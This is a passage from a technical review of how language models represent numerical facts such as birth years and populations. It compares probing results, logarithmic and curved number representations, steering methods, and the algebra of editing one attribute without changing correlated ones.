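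### Which attributes dominate

The layer-by-layer analysis covers two pairs, birth year with start of work and population with area. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary correlation between predictions and target for the two years rises quickly up to layer 10, about three tenths of the way through the model, and then levels off. That depth is in the range where birth-year edits worked best in Llama 2 7B.

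Takagi and colleagues conclude that birth year dominates start of work. In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year probe's fidelity peaks above 0.3 and its contamination stays below 0.2, while the start-of-work probe has fidelity below 0.2 and contamination above 0.4. Qwen2.5 32B has the same asymmetry with less contamination, and the other two models are broadly similar.

Takagi and colleagues also conclude that population dominates area, though the difference is milder for this pair. The population probe's fidelity is above 0.7 and its contamination below 0.3, while the area probe's fidelity is below 0.6 and its contamination above 0.4. The area probe could still be more faithful to area than to population, and they describe the gap between its two scores as smaller, not reversed.

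Sorting the same scores by the question the model received suggests another interpretation:

| Question about | Attribute held fixed | Probe for the attribute in the question | Probe for the attribute held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | Peaks above 0.3 | Above 0.4 |
| Start of work | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Below 0.2 |
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Above 0.4 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Below 0.3 |

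Probes trained on birth year and on start of work perform about the same. Both track birth year reasonably well when the question is about birth, and both track start of work poorly when the question is about work. The model may contain less information about when people started working. If so, its best guess is the birth year plus twenty-odd years, and the hidden state contains little about start of work that isn't already in the birth year. A probe trained on start of work would then in effect be a birth-year probe.

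If the model stores both years but mixes them, a better direction for editing might separate them. If it never learned when someone started work, there is no separate number to protect from an edit. Asking the models directly for both years and comparing their errors would help decide between these explanations.

For places, the area and population probes each seem to do better on their own attribute than the other probe does, so the two directions are at least partly distinct.

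Takagi and colleagues attribute the asymmetries to how often facts occur in training data. They cite earlier evidence that models use more of their parameters for popular facts, and suggest that less common attributes become mixed with the memory of related ones. They did not count how often either kind of fact occurs.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers some indirect support for this. It covers factual relations in OLMo-1B and GPT-J, whose training data is public. The more often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together in the training text, the more likely the model was to have a good linear map from one to the other. Above some frequency threshold, such a map was very likely to exist even early in training. This makes it plausible that birth years, which biographies nearly always give, have a cleaner linear representation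 than career start years, but it does not show that the rarer attribute ends up in the subspace of the more common one.

Overlap may also vary with depth. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) found that Llama models' representations of different attributes of chemical elements were superimposed in the intermediate layers and more clearly separated in later ones. Editing in later layers might therefore cause fewer side effects, but edits at the name lose their influence on comparisons after roughly the first half of the layers.

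### Do models amplify real correlations?

Takagi and colleagues go further and conclude that models "tend to systematically amplify" real-world correlations. Their evidence is that some probes transfer better than the correlation between the two attributes would suggest. The start-of-work probe even predicts birth years more accurately than the birth-year probe does.

However, a probe's accuracy when transferred between two attributes is different from the correlation between them. A model could store the exact area and population of every place and, when asked for either, represent the answer along the same direction at the end of the question. An area probe applied to population questions would then rank places perfectly by population, with a correlation of 1. The model's answers for area and population would still correlate at 0.574, as the true values do, so the shared direction would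 not exaggerate how closely the attributes are related.

A direct test would be to ask the model for both numbers and compare the correlation between its answers with the correlation between the true values for the same places. For birth year and start of work, this test could show only slight amplification, since their correlation is already 0.98.

The results with the name alone avoid part of this problem, because the prompt hasn't yet specified which number to give. They allow a rough check of whether transfer exceeds what natural correlations would produce. The average absolute correlation over all 56 pairs is 0.16, using the correlations from the larger samples and assuming zero for pairs that mix people with places. Probes with the accuracies in the table should therefore average 0.11 to 0.12 on other attributes if they read only their own. Chance adds about 0.02, because absolute values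 cannot cancel out.

The observed averages are 0.18 to 0.21, so there seems to be some transfer beyond natural correlation. The excess is small, though, and may come partly from the person–place pairs, which have no natural correlation to amplify.

Errors in the probes can also produce an excess. Suppose a model stores each place's population but nothing about its area. The best area probe will then rely on population, the only useful information available. Its predictions will correlate at up to 0.574 with area and up to 1 with population. The model would seem to have merged the two attributes, although it stores only one. This would also explain how a probe can predict another attribute better than the one it was trained to predict.

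*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this kind of error in text classifiers that did not use a concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's main task, a probe for it was about 50% accurate, which is chance. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation increased, even though the concept was still absent from the representation.

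A probe with few PLS components may also show more overlap between attributes than there is. In the earlier hypothetical model with separate directions for birth and death years, the first PLS direction mixes the two almost equally, and further components can let the regression separate them. Takagi and colleagues chose the number of components by how well the probe predicted its own attribute, which doesn't necessarily minimise the probe's dependence on other attributes.

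The researchers also chose the five combinations of layer and components with the highest absolute correlation for each pair, and found larger transfer between some attributes, although choosing the highest values exaggerates overlap. In this analysis, transfer between attributes grew with model size in Llama, whereas in Qwen the larger model improved mainly on each probe's own attribute.

Robbani (2026) shows in *Readable, Faithful, Used* how large this selection effect can be, though the study covers demographic groups in Mistral 7B, not numerical attributes. Choosing the best of 1,024 attention heads, which are separate units within the attention layers, could produce a rank correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 from noise alone. Chance should matter much less for Takagi and colleagues because their test set has hundreds of people or places, but their alternative analysis still selects the settings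 that mix the attributes most.

The test set is large enough to detect the bigger asymmetries but not fine differences. For a partial correlation near zero, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.10 with 402 people and ±0.07 with 777 places. These margins do not account for uncertainty from training the probes. Wikidata entities with every required attribute may be better documented than most, so the results may not hold for obscure people and places.

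Partial correlation also removes only the specified confounder. Takagi and colleagues hold one attribute fixed at a time and acknowledge that their method doesn't scale to several at once. When they compare birth year with start of work, for example, death year can still influence the result. Categories can be confounders too. A probe that detects whether a name refers to a country, a city or a village will predict both area and population, and holding either number fixed won't remove all the information about the category. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifier probes often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on such spurious correlations.

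The results are therefore better evidence that probes for different attributes overlap than that the model exaggerates how the attributes are related.

### A shared direction for some attributes

Takagi and colleagues did not find a single subspace that represents every kind of number. Much of the same team had searched for such a subspace more directly in an earlier paper, *大規模言語モデルにおいて数値属性間で共有されるスケーリングベクトルの解析とその応用* (roughly, "Analysis and application of scaling vectors shared between numerical attributes in large language models"), by 峰岸 (Minegishi), 高木 (Takagi) and colleagues (2025). They use "scaling vector" to mean a direction that raises or lowers numbers across several attributes.

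The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and nine attributes, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples for each. To make values such as years and areas more comparable, each attribute's values were transformed to be closer to a standard normal distribution. A PLS probe was then trained on all but one of the attributes and tested on the one left out. All the hidden states came from layer 10, at the last token of the question.

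The probe could put birth years, death years and areas in roughly the right order, each time without having trained on that attribute. This is a stricter test than transfer between a single pair, because the probe has to find something that works for many attributes. But when the experimenters left out birth year, the training data still included death year and start of work, so the result may show a shared scale for years rather than for numbers in general. The area result suggests a general scale more strongly, but the paper names only eight of its nine attributes, and if the ninth is population, this result could have a similar explanation.

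Latitude and longitude had no such common direction. This would make sense if the direction represents magnitude, because a higher latitude or longitude isn't a larger amount of anything. This result and the weak average transfer in the later study favour partial overlap among certain attributes, especially years, over a single scale for all numbers.

### Reading a number and using it

A probe can find a number that the model doesn't use for its answer. Emneby and colleagues showed this for directions fitted to birth years. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where probes on written numbers reached 94.81% accuracy but the model's stated answers reached only 55.06%.

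*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for attributes of entities. When asked questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, models often contradicted their own numerical knowledge because they relied on superficial cues. So even if a probe accurately recovers a river's length, the model may compare rivers on some other basis.

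Robbani distinguishes whether information can be read from a model, whether its arrangement matches the world, and whether the model uses it. In Mistral 7B, the arrangement of some demographic groups matched real differences in their survey answers fairly well. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. For the pair of attributes with the most accurate arrangement, no effect on the answers survived statistical correction. These tests didn't involve numerical attributes, but they show that an accurate internal arrangement need not influence the output.

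Takagi and colleagues made no edits, so their study cannot show that the overlap they measured causes side effects. Showing that requires changing hidden states and observing the answers, as El-Shangiti and colleagues did for comparisons. Minegishi and colleagues had already edited hidden states along the PLS directions for some of their attributes in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 21 edit strengths and measured how the answers changed on 100 test examples.

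Edits along the birth-year direction changed the model's answer for Diana Mosley, an English aristocrat, from 1910 to as late as 1960 or as early as 1848. Across attributes, side effects were larger where probes transferred better. Editing along the birth-year direction also changed the death year, and vice versa. This is the best available evidence that probe transfer can predict the side effects of edits to numerical attributes, though it comes from one model and a subset of attributes.

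Probe transfer does not settle why the side effects occur. The probes and the edits both used directions from the same kind of PLS fit, so a direction that mixes birth year and death year would produce both transfer and side effects, even if the model stores the two years separately. One could repeat the edits with a birth-year direction fitted on people whose birth and death years are uncorrelated. Any side effects that largely disappeared would have come from the correlation in the original sample.

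## Why equal edits do not produce equal changes in a number

Heinzerling and Inui increased the strength of their edits in equal steps, but the model's answers rarely changed by equal amounts. Along one direction, its answer for Karl Popper's birth year stayed at 1902 for more than half of the strengths they list, then jumped to 1930 and later to 1955. Its answers for populations were even more erratic. One small step changed its answer for Zittau from 40,000 people to 10 million.

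Several features of language models could make equal edits change a number by unequal amounts. The hidden states may store the logarithm of a number, in which case equal steps multiply the number instead of adding to it. The model also writes a number digit by digit or in short groups of digits, and each piece either changes or stays the same. Some numerals are so common in the training text that the model may output them by default. The hidden states for successive numbers may also lie along a curve, in which case an edit in a straight line soon moves off it. These could all be true at once. Logarithmic and curved representations have the most evidence, but nearly all of it concerns numbers written in the prompt or computed from it, not numerical attributes of entities.

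### Logarithmic spacing

If a hidden state's position along a direction is proportional to the logarithm of a number n, an edit of strength α changes the number to

n′ = n · exp(cα)

where c is a constant. An edit that turns 10,000 into 20,000 would then turn one million into two million. Halfway between 1,000 and one million on this scale is about 31,600, not 500,500.

Logarithmic spacing could matter a great deal for populations, but it makes almost no difference for years. The logarithmic midpoint between 1900 and 2000 is 1949.4, less than a year from the ordinary midpoint, so this spacing can't explain why Popper's birth year jumps by decades.

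Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used probes to predict log₂(n) from hidden states, so their title, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, is compatible with the logarithmic account. "Linearly" refers to how the probe reads the hidden state, not to the spacing of the numbers. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and non-linear probes did no better than linear ones. The probes recovered a number's rough size much better than its exact value, and at every layer, fewer than half of their predictions came within 1%.

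Yuchi and colleagues also fitted probes to log₂(n), using prompts that ask a model to compare two numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In Mistral 7B, R² was above 0.998 and the median error was about 2.3% of the number. On numbers in scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to about 19%. The direction also depends on notation. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary decimals. Yuchi and colleagues read the logarithm from hidden states but did not edit them, so their results don't show whether moving it changes an answer.

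### The Weber's law study

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. Logarithmic spacing would produce this pattern, because it puts 10 and 20 as far apart as 100 and 200. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tests for such spacing in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

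The main experiment used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each placed in five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged the hidden states over the five sentences, measured the distance d between every pair of numbers, and fitted three formulas:

- Linear: d = a + b·|n₁ − n₂|
- Logarithmic: d = a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|
- Power law: d = a + b·|n₁^β − n₂^β|

A power law with β = 1 is linear, and one with β close to 0 is nearly logarithmic. For numbers, β was about 0.01. At the best layers in Llama, the logarithmic formula had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear one. The linear formula never fitted best for numbers, durations or distances in either model at any of the 16 layers in the main analysis. A later test on Qwen2.5 7B also favoured logarithmic spacing, though the fit was weaker, with an R² of up to 0.54 in the middle of the tested layers.

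Digit count could also explain the distances, since 100 has more digits than 10 as well as being larger. Cacioli found that adding log-magnitude to digit count explained a further 55–63% of the variance, while adding digit count to log-magnitude explained a further 8–15%.

Cacioli uses these results to reconcile the linear and logarithmic findings. The spacing is logarithmic over the whole range, but a logarithmic curve is almost straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can still recover the numbers. The argument is sound, as the midpoint of 1900 and 2000 illustrates. But Cacioli describes Zhu and colleagues as having found a linear scale, even though they used log₂(n) as the target, so the findings conflicted less than the study suggests.

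To test whether the models use this spacing, Cacioli fitted a probe to the logarithms of the 26 numbers and added its direction to hidden states while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The original plan was to use pairs of written digits, but the models answered nearly all of those correctly, and edits could hardly shift them. With the harder prompts, edits at layer 5 of Llama changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. (The size of that later effect is unclear, because a table gives 0.1 percentage points and the text 1.1.)

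This is weak evidence about the effect of edits. With 26 numbers and 4,096 coordinates, many different directions fit the training data perfectly, and Cacioli acknowledges that the probe's direction is not unique. The test also measured only which of two quantities the model called larger, so it can't show whether a number doubled when it should have. Still, the layer result suggests that the layer with the clearest number scale may be a poor place to edit, because moving along the scale there may do very little.

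### Digits and common numerals

Every year from 1000 to 9999 has four digits, so the size of a jump between years depends on which digit changes, not on the digit count. Suppose a model always writes the most probable digit, and after "19" it gives "0" a probability of 0.7 and "1" a probability of 0.2. An edit that shifts these to 0.5 and 0.45 has a large effect inside the model, but the answer still begins with 190. A small further edit can make "1" more probable than "0" and move the answer into the 1910s. If the second digit changes instead, the answer moves to a different century, as when one of Heinzerling and Inui's edits turned 1902 into 1619.

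Zhu and colleagues showed that a model can treat the digits of a written number separately. They asked Mistral 7B for the sum of 5678 and 1234, and replaced the hidden state at one digit of 5678 with the corresponding state from a prompt containing 9999. Replacing the state at the 5 gave 10912, which is 9678 + 1234. Replacing it at the 8 gave 6913, which is 5679 + 1234. A probe could read the whole number, 9999, from the state inserted at that last digit, but the model evidently used only the final 9.

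They also tried additive edits on the results of four-digit sums. Adding a fixed amount of the probe's direction to layers 14–19 made the answer larger in 73% of cases, their best result. Any increase counted as a success, so this figure doesn't measure control over the amount. In their example, 2936 + 3519, the edit changed the answer from 6455 to 12515. The answer nearly doubled, as it might on a logarithmic scale, but its first digit and number of digits also changed. Because the example uses only one edit strength, it can't distinguish between these explanations.

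Heinzerling and Inui suspected that edited answers tend toward common numerals, such as the populations of China and the world. In Cacioli's analysis of about six million mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web text, the frequency of a number n fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.77, so a number ten times as large appeared about a sixth as often.

To check whether frequency alone could produce the logarithmic spacing, Cacioli also studied 26 nouns about as common as the 26 numbers. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and were hardly related to frequency, so frequency is an unlikely explanation for the spacing of the hidden states. But this doesn't test whether the model is more likely to write common numerals in its answers. One could test that by editing the model's representations of many towns of different sizes, then checking whether the answers cluster at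 the same few figures and whether those figures are unusually common in the training text.

### Sinusoidal representations

Another account represents a number with several waves at once. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has the same height at 3, 13 and 23, but a slower wave can tell these apart. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe on this principle for the numbers 0 to 999. It scores each candidate n by

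score(n) = Σₖ zₖ aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖ n)

and predicts the n with the highest score. The values zₖ come from the hidden state through a linear map. The probe also learns the height aₖ, starting point φₖ and frequency fₖ of each wave. On numbers in ordinary text, it was usually more than 90% accurate across the layers of six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families.

The formula may explain why a straight edit could fail to move a number smoothly. Increasing one zₖ raises the score of every number where that wave is high. If the wave repeats every 10 numbers, the edit favours all numbers with a certain last digit, including those far from the starting number. To add a fixed amount to n, an edit would have to shift each wave by a different angle, and the vector that does this depends on the starting number.

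Cacioli's results don't rule out such waves. Cacioli planned to look for them only if the three distance formulas fitted poorly, which never happened. The choice of numbers would also have hidden some of them, because 16 of the 26 are multiples of ten, and a wave with a period of 10 has the same height at every multiple of ten. Log-magnitude may therefore describe the broad arrangement of the hidden states while waves carry the exact digits.

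Štefánik and colleagues used their probe to correct mistakes in arithmetic. For each possible result y, they constructed a vector e_y that the probe would read as y. When the model got a multiplication or division wrong, they replaced its hidden state h with

h′ = αh + (1 − α)e_y

where y was the correct result. Depending on the layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors in the three models they tested.

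The experimenters had to know the right answer in advance, and they report results for the best α in each combination of layer, operation and probe. They edited only wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how often the edit would make a right answer wrong. The method is useful for editing because the experimenter specifies a number instead of a strength. But most errors remained even at the best layer, and the numbers were results of arithmetic, not facts about people or places.

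### Manifold steering

When the hidden states for a number lie on a curve, a smooth movement of the state can change the answer suddenly. Suppose the states for ages 0 to 100 are evenly spaced around a semicircle, and the model gives the age whose state is nearest. A straight edit from 0 to 100 runs along the diameter, and the answer stays at 0 until the midpoint, then jumps to 100. Other straight edits have less and less effect as they continue. If an edit starts at age 50 and moves parallel to the diameter towards 100, in steps as long as the radius, the answer goes to 75, then 85, then 90.

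Manifold steering follows the curve instead of cutting across it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested it in Llama 3.1 8B on weekdays, months, letters and ages. A typical age prompt says that Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older, and asks how old Bob is. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, reduce them to 64 dimensions with PCA, and average them over all prompts with the same correct answer. This gives one average state per age, from 10 to 100.
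2. Fit a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is the position in the list of ages.
3. To move from one age to another, increase u in equal steps and replace the hidden state's position in the 64 dimensions with the point s(u). The rest of the hidden state stays as it is.

With endpoints h₀ and h₁ at positions u₀ and u₁, and t running from 0 to 1, the two paths are

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

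curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved and straight edits at 50 points along each path. Curved edits moved probability through the neighbouring values in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Straight edits often moved probability directly between distant values. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single valid answer.

To measure this, they fitted a second curve to the model's unedited output probabilities and calculated how far the edited outputs were from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when p and q are identical. They also checked whether distances between hidden states matched distances along the output curve.

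| Task | Straying, curved edit | Straying, straight edit | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, straight edits strayed about 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as curved edits did. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. The published formula defines them as averages over the path, but an average of 5.21 for curved edits to ages would mean that even those edits produced almost nothing like natural outputs. The figures may instead be totals over many points, in which case the comparison would still hold.

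Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, months and letters, the resulting paths matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78. For ages, the only task with numbers, the R² was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight path. The fitted curve is therefore still the better match for ages, but it describes what controls the answer less completely than in the other tasks.

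The comparison also favours the curved edit because the curve passes through the average state for every intermediate age, while the straight edit uses only the two endpoints. This advantage has little to do with curvature, so short straight segments between neighbouring averages might do nearly as well and would be an informative control.

### How much curvature matters

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the curvature directly in artificial data. They placed two groups of points on part of a sphere in 512 dimensions and tried to move points from one group towards the other. When the surface was nearly flat, straight and curved edits performed about equally. As curvature increased, straight edits pushed the points further off the surface, and the advantage of curved edits grew.

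The method uses kernel PCA, which maps hidden states into a new space where some curved shapes become straight. The method adds a step of fixed length in that space, then approximately converts the result back into a hidden state. Equal steps in the new space become steps of different lengths and directions in the original space, depending on the starting point.

The results in language models were mixed. Raval and colleagues steered four behaviours, such as power-seeking, and four tones, such as rudeness, in two small models. The curved method did better than linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in five, although they write in the abstract that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering. In Llama 3.2 1B, the curved method raised the rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, while linear steering raised it by 86. None of the tests involved numbers, but the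 results suggest measuring how curved an attribute's representation is before replacing a simple edit with a more complicated one.

### Calibrating an edit to a chosen number

An experimenter who wants the model to give 1929 as Popper's birth year can't calculate the edit strength needed from a single test edit. The practical approach is to try many strengths and check whether any gives the target year. This may still fail. Along the direction that worked best for Popper, the listed answers jump from 1968 to 2012, and a finer search might find a strength that gives 1990, or the model might skip that year. Results for one person may not carry over to another, because the edit starts from a different hidden state.

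For populations, it makes sense to space the trial strengths by the ratios they produce and to measure errors as percentages, but errors in dates have to be measured in years. Yuchi and colleagues' median error of 2.3% would be about 900 people for a town of 40,000, which is often acceptable, but about 44 years for a birth year of 1902. A direction fitted to numbers of every size is therefore a poor starting point for editing years, however high its R². It would be better to fit one to years alone and judge it by the years the model gives after an edit.

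Manifold steering specifies the target directly by moving the hidden state to the average for people born in 1929. This requires enough people born in each year. Modell's curve for release years, fitted to thousands of works, suggests that this is feasible for dates. But few towns have exactly the same population, so an experimenter would have to average over population ranges, and the width of those ranges would limit the edit's precision.

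Success on weekdays, letters and ages doesn't show that the method works for facts such as birth years. In those tasks, Llama computed the answer from the prompt, and the edit changed that answer at layer 28 of 32, just before the model wrote it. Birth-year edits usually act on the person's name, much earlier, and later layers still have to turn the edited state into an answer. Llama 3.1 can also write an age as a single token, whereas a year takes at least two, and Wurgaft and colleagues measured only the next token. They leave longer outputs and intermediate quantities to future work.

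Averaging by birth year also captures differences in other attributes, such as death year, because people born later tend to die later. Wurgaft and colleagues controlled two coordinates separately in a task where Llama learned the positions of arbitrary words on a five-by-five grid from the prompt. They could move an answer vertically with little horizontal change, but every position on that grid had examples to average. Most positions on a grid of birth and death years are empty. For example, nobody born in 1800 died in 1990. A surface fitted to real people would have to estimate the hidden states at those positions without examples.

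## Building directions that leave other attributes unchanged

If later layers read a person's birth year and death year along two known directions, a few lines of algebra give an edit that changes one year and leaves the other alone. The harder parts are deciding whether the death year should change too, and finding directions that the model actually reads, not just ones that predict its answers. Researchers have built several methods for separating attributes inside language models, but have tested them on tone, personality traits, social bias and similar behaviour, not on correlated numerical attributes of people or places.

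### What should stay fixed

If an edit moves Karl Popper's birth year to 1929 and leaves his death year at 1994, he dies at 65, which is plausible. If it moves his birth year to 2012 and leaves his death year unchanged, he dies before he is born. Heinzerling and Inui's side-effect scores don't distinguish between these cases, because they count any steady change in the death year as a side effect, even when the new birth year requires one.

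Some of the dependence between attributes is spurious. Higher places tend to have smaller populations, but a town could lie 500 metres higher and keep all its inhabitants, so editing its elevation should not change its population. Birth and death years are also linked by a real constraint, since nobody dies before being born and the longest documented life lasted 122 years.

This constraint is much looser than the correlation of 0.96 between the two years. For a man who died in 1994, any birth year from about 1872 onwards is possible, and within that range an experimenter can hold the death year fixed and still get a coherent life. Outside it, something else has to stay fixed, and the obvious candidate is the lifespan. A Popper born in 1850 would then die in 1942. (The same rule has a Popper born in 2012 die in 2104, so for that edit the sensible answer is that he is still alive.)

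An edit can also conflict with facts other than the second number. Popper published *Logik der Forschung* in 1934, so even a birth year of 1929 would mean he published it at the age of five. Editing a single number can't make all these facts consistent, so an experimenter has to say in advance which answers the edit should preserve.

### The cost of separating two readings

Suppose that later layers read the first attribute as w₁·h and the second as w₂·h, where h is the hidden state and w₁ and w₂ have length one. Call these the readout directions, and let c = w₁·w₂ be the cosine of the angle between them. Adding w₁ to h raises the first reading by 1 and the second by c. An edit v that isolates the first attribute has to satisfy w₁·v = 1 and w₂·v = 0. One can build it as follows:

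1. Subtract from w₁ its component along w₂, which leaves w₁ − c w₂. The second reading no longer changes, because w₂·(w₁ − c w₂) = c − c = 0.
2. Check the first reading. It now changes by w₁·(w₁ − c w₂) = 1 − c², which is less than intended.
3. Divide by this amount to restore the full effect:

v = (w₁ − c w₂) / (1 − c²)

The squared length of w₁ − c w₂ is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², so v has length 1/√(1 − c²). No shorter edit has the same two effects, because a component perpendicular to the plane of w₁ and w₂ would lengthen the edit without changing either reading.

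| Cosine c | Angle | Edit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53° | 1.56w₁ − 0.94w₂ | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 5.26w₁ − 4.74w₂ | 2.29 |
| 0.98 | 11° | 25.3w₁ − 24.7w₂ | 5.03 |

When two readouts are nearly parallel, almost any edit that moves one also moves the other. At c = 0.98, the component of w₁ perpendicular to w₂ is only 0.2 long. An edit that leaves the second readout unchanged can act only through that component, so it must be about five times as long as an edit along w₁ to have the same effect. Accepting some side effect in exchange for a shorter edit doesn't help much. With the length limited to 2, the smallest possible side effect is still 0.64, compared with 0.98 for the edit along w₁.

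A long edit is more likely to push the hidden state outside the range the model normally produces. It also magnifies errors in the estimate of w₂. If the estimate is off by five degrees, the remaining side effect can reach 0.11 at c = 0.6 and 0.44 at c = 0.98.

Holding the lifespan fixed can take a much shorter edit than holding the death year fixed. If both readings are in years on the same scale, it means raising both by 1. The shortest edit that does so is (w₁ + w₂)/(1 + c), which has length 1.005 at c = 0.98. When the readouts are nearly parallel, this is barely longer than the shortest edit that raises the birth year by 1 without constraining the death year.

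All this assumes that later layers read both attributes linearly, each along a single direction shared by all people. The jumps in Popper's edited birth year suggest that the model's answers don't change smoothly with the readings. The linear account may hold for small edits and fail for an edit five times as long. It also doesn't cover side effects that arise because later layers compute the death year from the birth year.

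### Fitted directions can reverse a side effect

The formula requires readout directions, but experimenters usually have directions fitted to data, which can be very different. In the earlier hypothetical model, which stores birth and death year along orthogonal directions b and d, the first PLS direction for birth year is b + 0.96d up to scale, and by the same reasoning the one for death year is 0.96b + d. The cosine between these two fitted directions is 0.9992, although the model's readout directions are orthogonal.

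If these fitted directions are used as readouts, the formula subtracts 0.9992 times the death-year direction from the birth-year direction, leaving a multiple of b − 0.96d.

| Multiple of the death-year direction subtracted | Change in death year per year of birth year |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.96 |
| 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.9992 | −0.96 |

The side effect stays the same size but changes sign. An experimenter who checked the edit with the death-year PLS direction would not notice, because the reading along that direction does not change, by construction. The correct multiple is 0.96, and the formula's value is off by only 0.04.

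In this hypothetical model, a full two-component PLS regression recovers b for the birth year and d for the death year, so the directions need no further separation. Real hidden states are noisier, and a regression flexible enough to separate the two years may find an inert direction, as the least-squares probe of Emneby and colleagues did. Distributed alignment search avoids this tradeoff by learning directions from the effects of interventions.

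### When the order of orthogonalization matters

Orthogonalization subtracts from one direction its component along another, as in step 1 above. With several attributes, a common approach is to keep the first direction unchanged, then go through the rest in order, subtracting from each its components along the directions already processed.

The result depends on the order in which the directions are built. If death year comes first, edits along the new birth-year direction don't change the death-year reading. If birth year comes first, its direction stays the same, and edits along it still change the death-year reading by c. In a longer sequence, only edits along the last direction are certain to leave every other reading unchanged.

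Isolating an attribute requires making its direction orthogonal to the original directions of all the others. For two unit vectors w₁ and w₂ with cosine c, this gives w₁ − c w₂ and w₂ − c w₁, whose cosine is −c. So the shortest edits that isolate two overlapping attributes are not orthogonal to each other.

Projection onto a null space handles any number of protected attributes at once. Let the columns of a matrix B be the readout directions to protect. Their null space contains every change to the hidden state that none of them registers, and the matrix

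P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

projects onto it. The isolated edit is then v = Pw₁ / (w₁·Pw₁), with length 1/‖Pw₁‖. For one protected attribute this is the formula derived above. The order of the columns makes no difference, because P depends only on the subspace they span.

Protecting another direction either lengthens the edit or leaves its length unchanged. At two to six PLS directions per attribute, protecting the five other attributes in Heinzerling and Inui's original set would rule out about 10 to 30 directions. That is a small fraction of the 5,120 dimensions, but if the attributes share a scale of magnitude, ruling out those directions will remove much of what the edit needs.

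### Erasing the correlated attribute

Concept erasure changes the hidden states themselves, so that no linear probe can predict a chosen attribute from them. Belrose and colleagues' *LEACE* (2023) does this with the smallest possible average change. Let a be the vector of covariances between each coordinate of the hidden state and the attribute, which for a single number is the first PLS direction up to scale. The erasing matrix P then has to satisfy Pa = 0. This determines what P removes but not where it sends everything else, and *LEACE* uses that freedom to keep the hidden states close to where they were. The best choice is usually an oblique projection, not an orthogonal one. For a single number it reduces to

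h′ = h − a · [β·(h − m)] / (β·a)

where m is the mean hidden state and β holds the coefficients of an ordinary least-squares probe. The method reads the attribute with the probe and subtracts the corresponding amount along a.

This removes far too much when the years are strongly correlated. If birth and death years correlate at 0.96, anything uncorrelated with death year can correlate with birth year at no more than √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. After perfect erasure of death year, a linear probe for birth year could therefore reach an R² of at most 0.08. An appendix to *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) works out the extreme case of erasing an entire vector of numbers. Every direction in the original representation has at least a small covariance with that vector, so the only map that satisfies the condition sets everything to zero.

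*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a second condition. Its method, SPLICE, requires Pa₂ = 0 and Pa₁ = a₁, where a₁ holds the covariances with the attribute to keep and a₂ holds those with the attribute to remove. It again changes the hidden states as little as it can. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the strength of the covariance would be a weaker condition. The preserved information could then move to a new direction, which later layers might not use.

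Meeting the second condition can distort every hidden state. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that a linear map that keeps one direction and removes another, whose cosine with the first is ρ, must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This bound equals the length of the isolated edit. For the two PLS directions in the hypothetical model, it is 24.5. When the directions lie on the same line, no such map exists.

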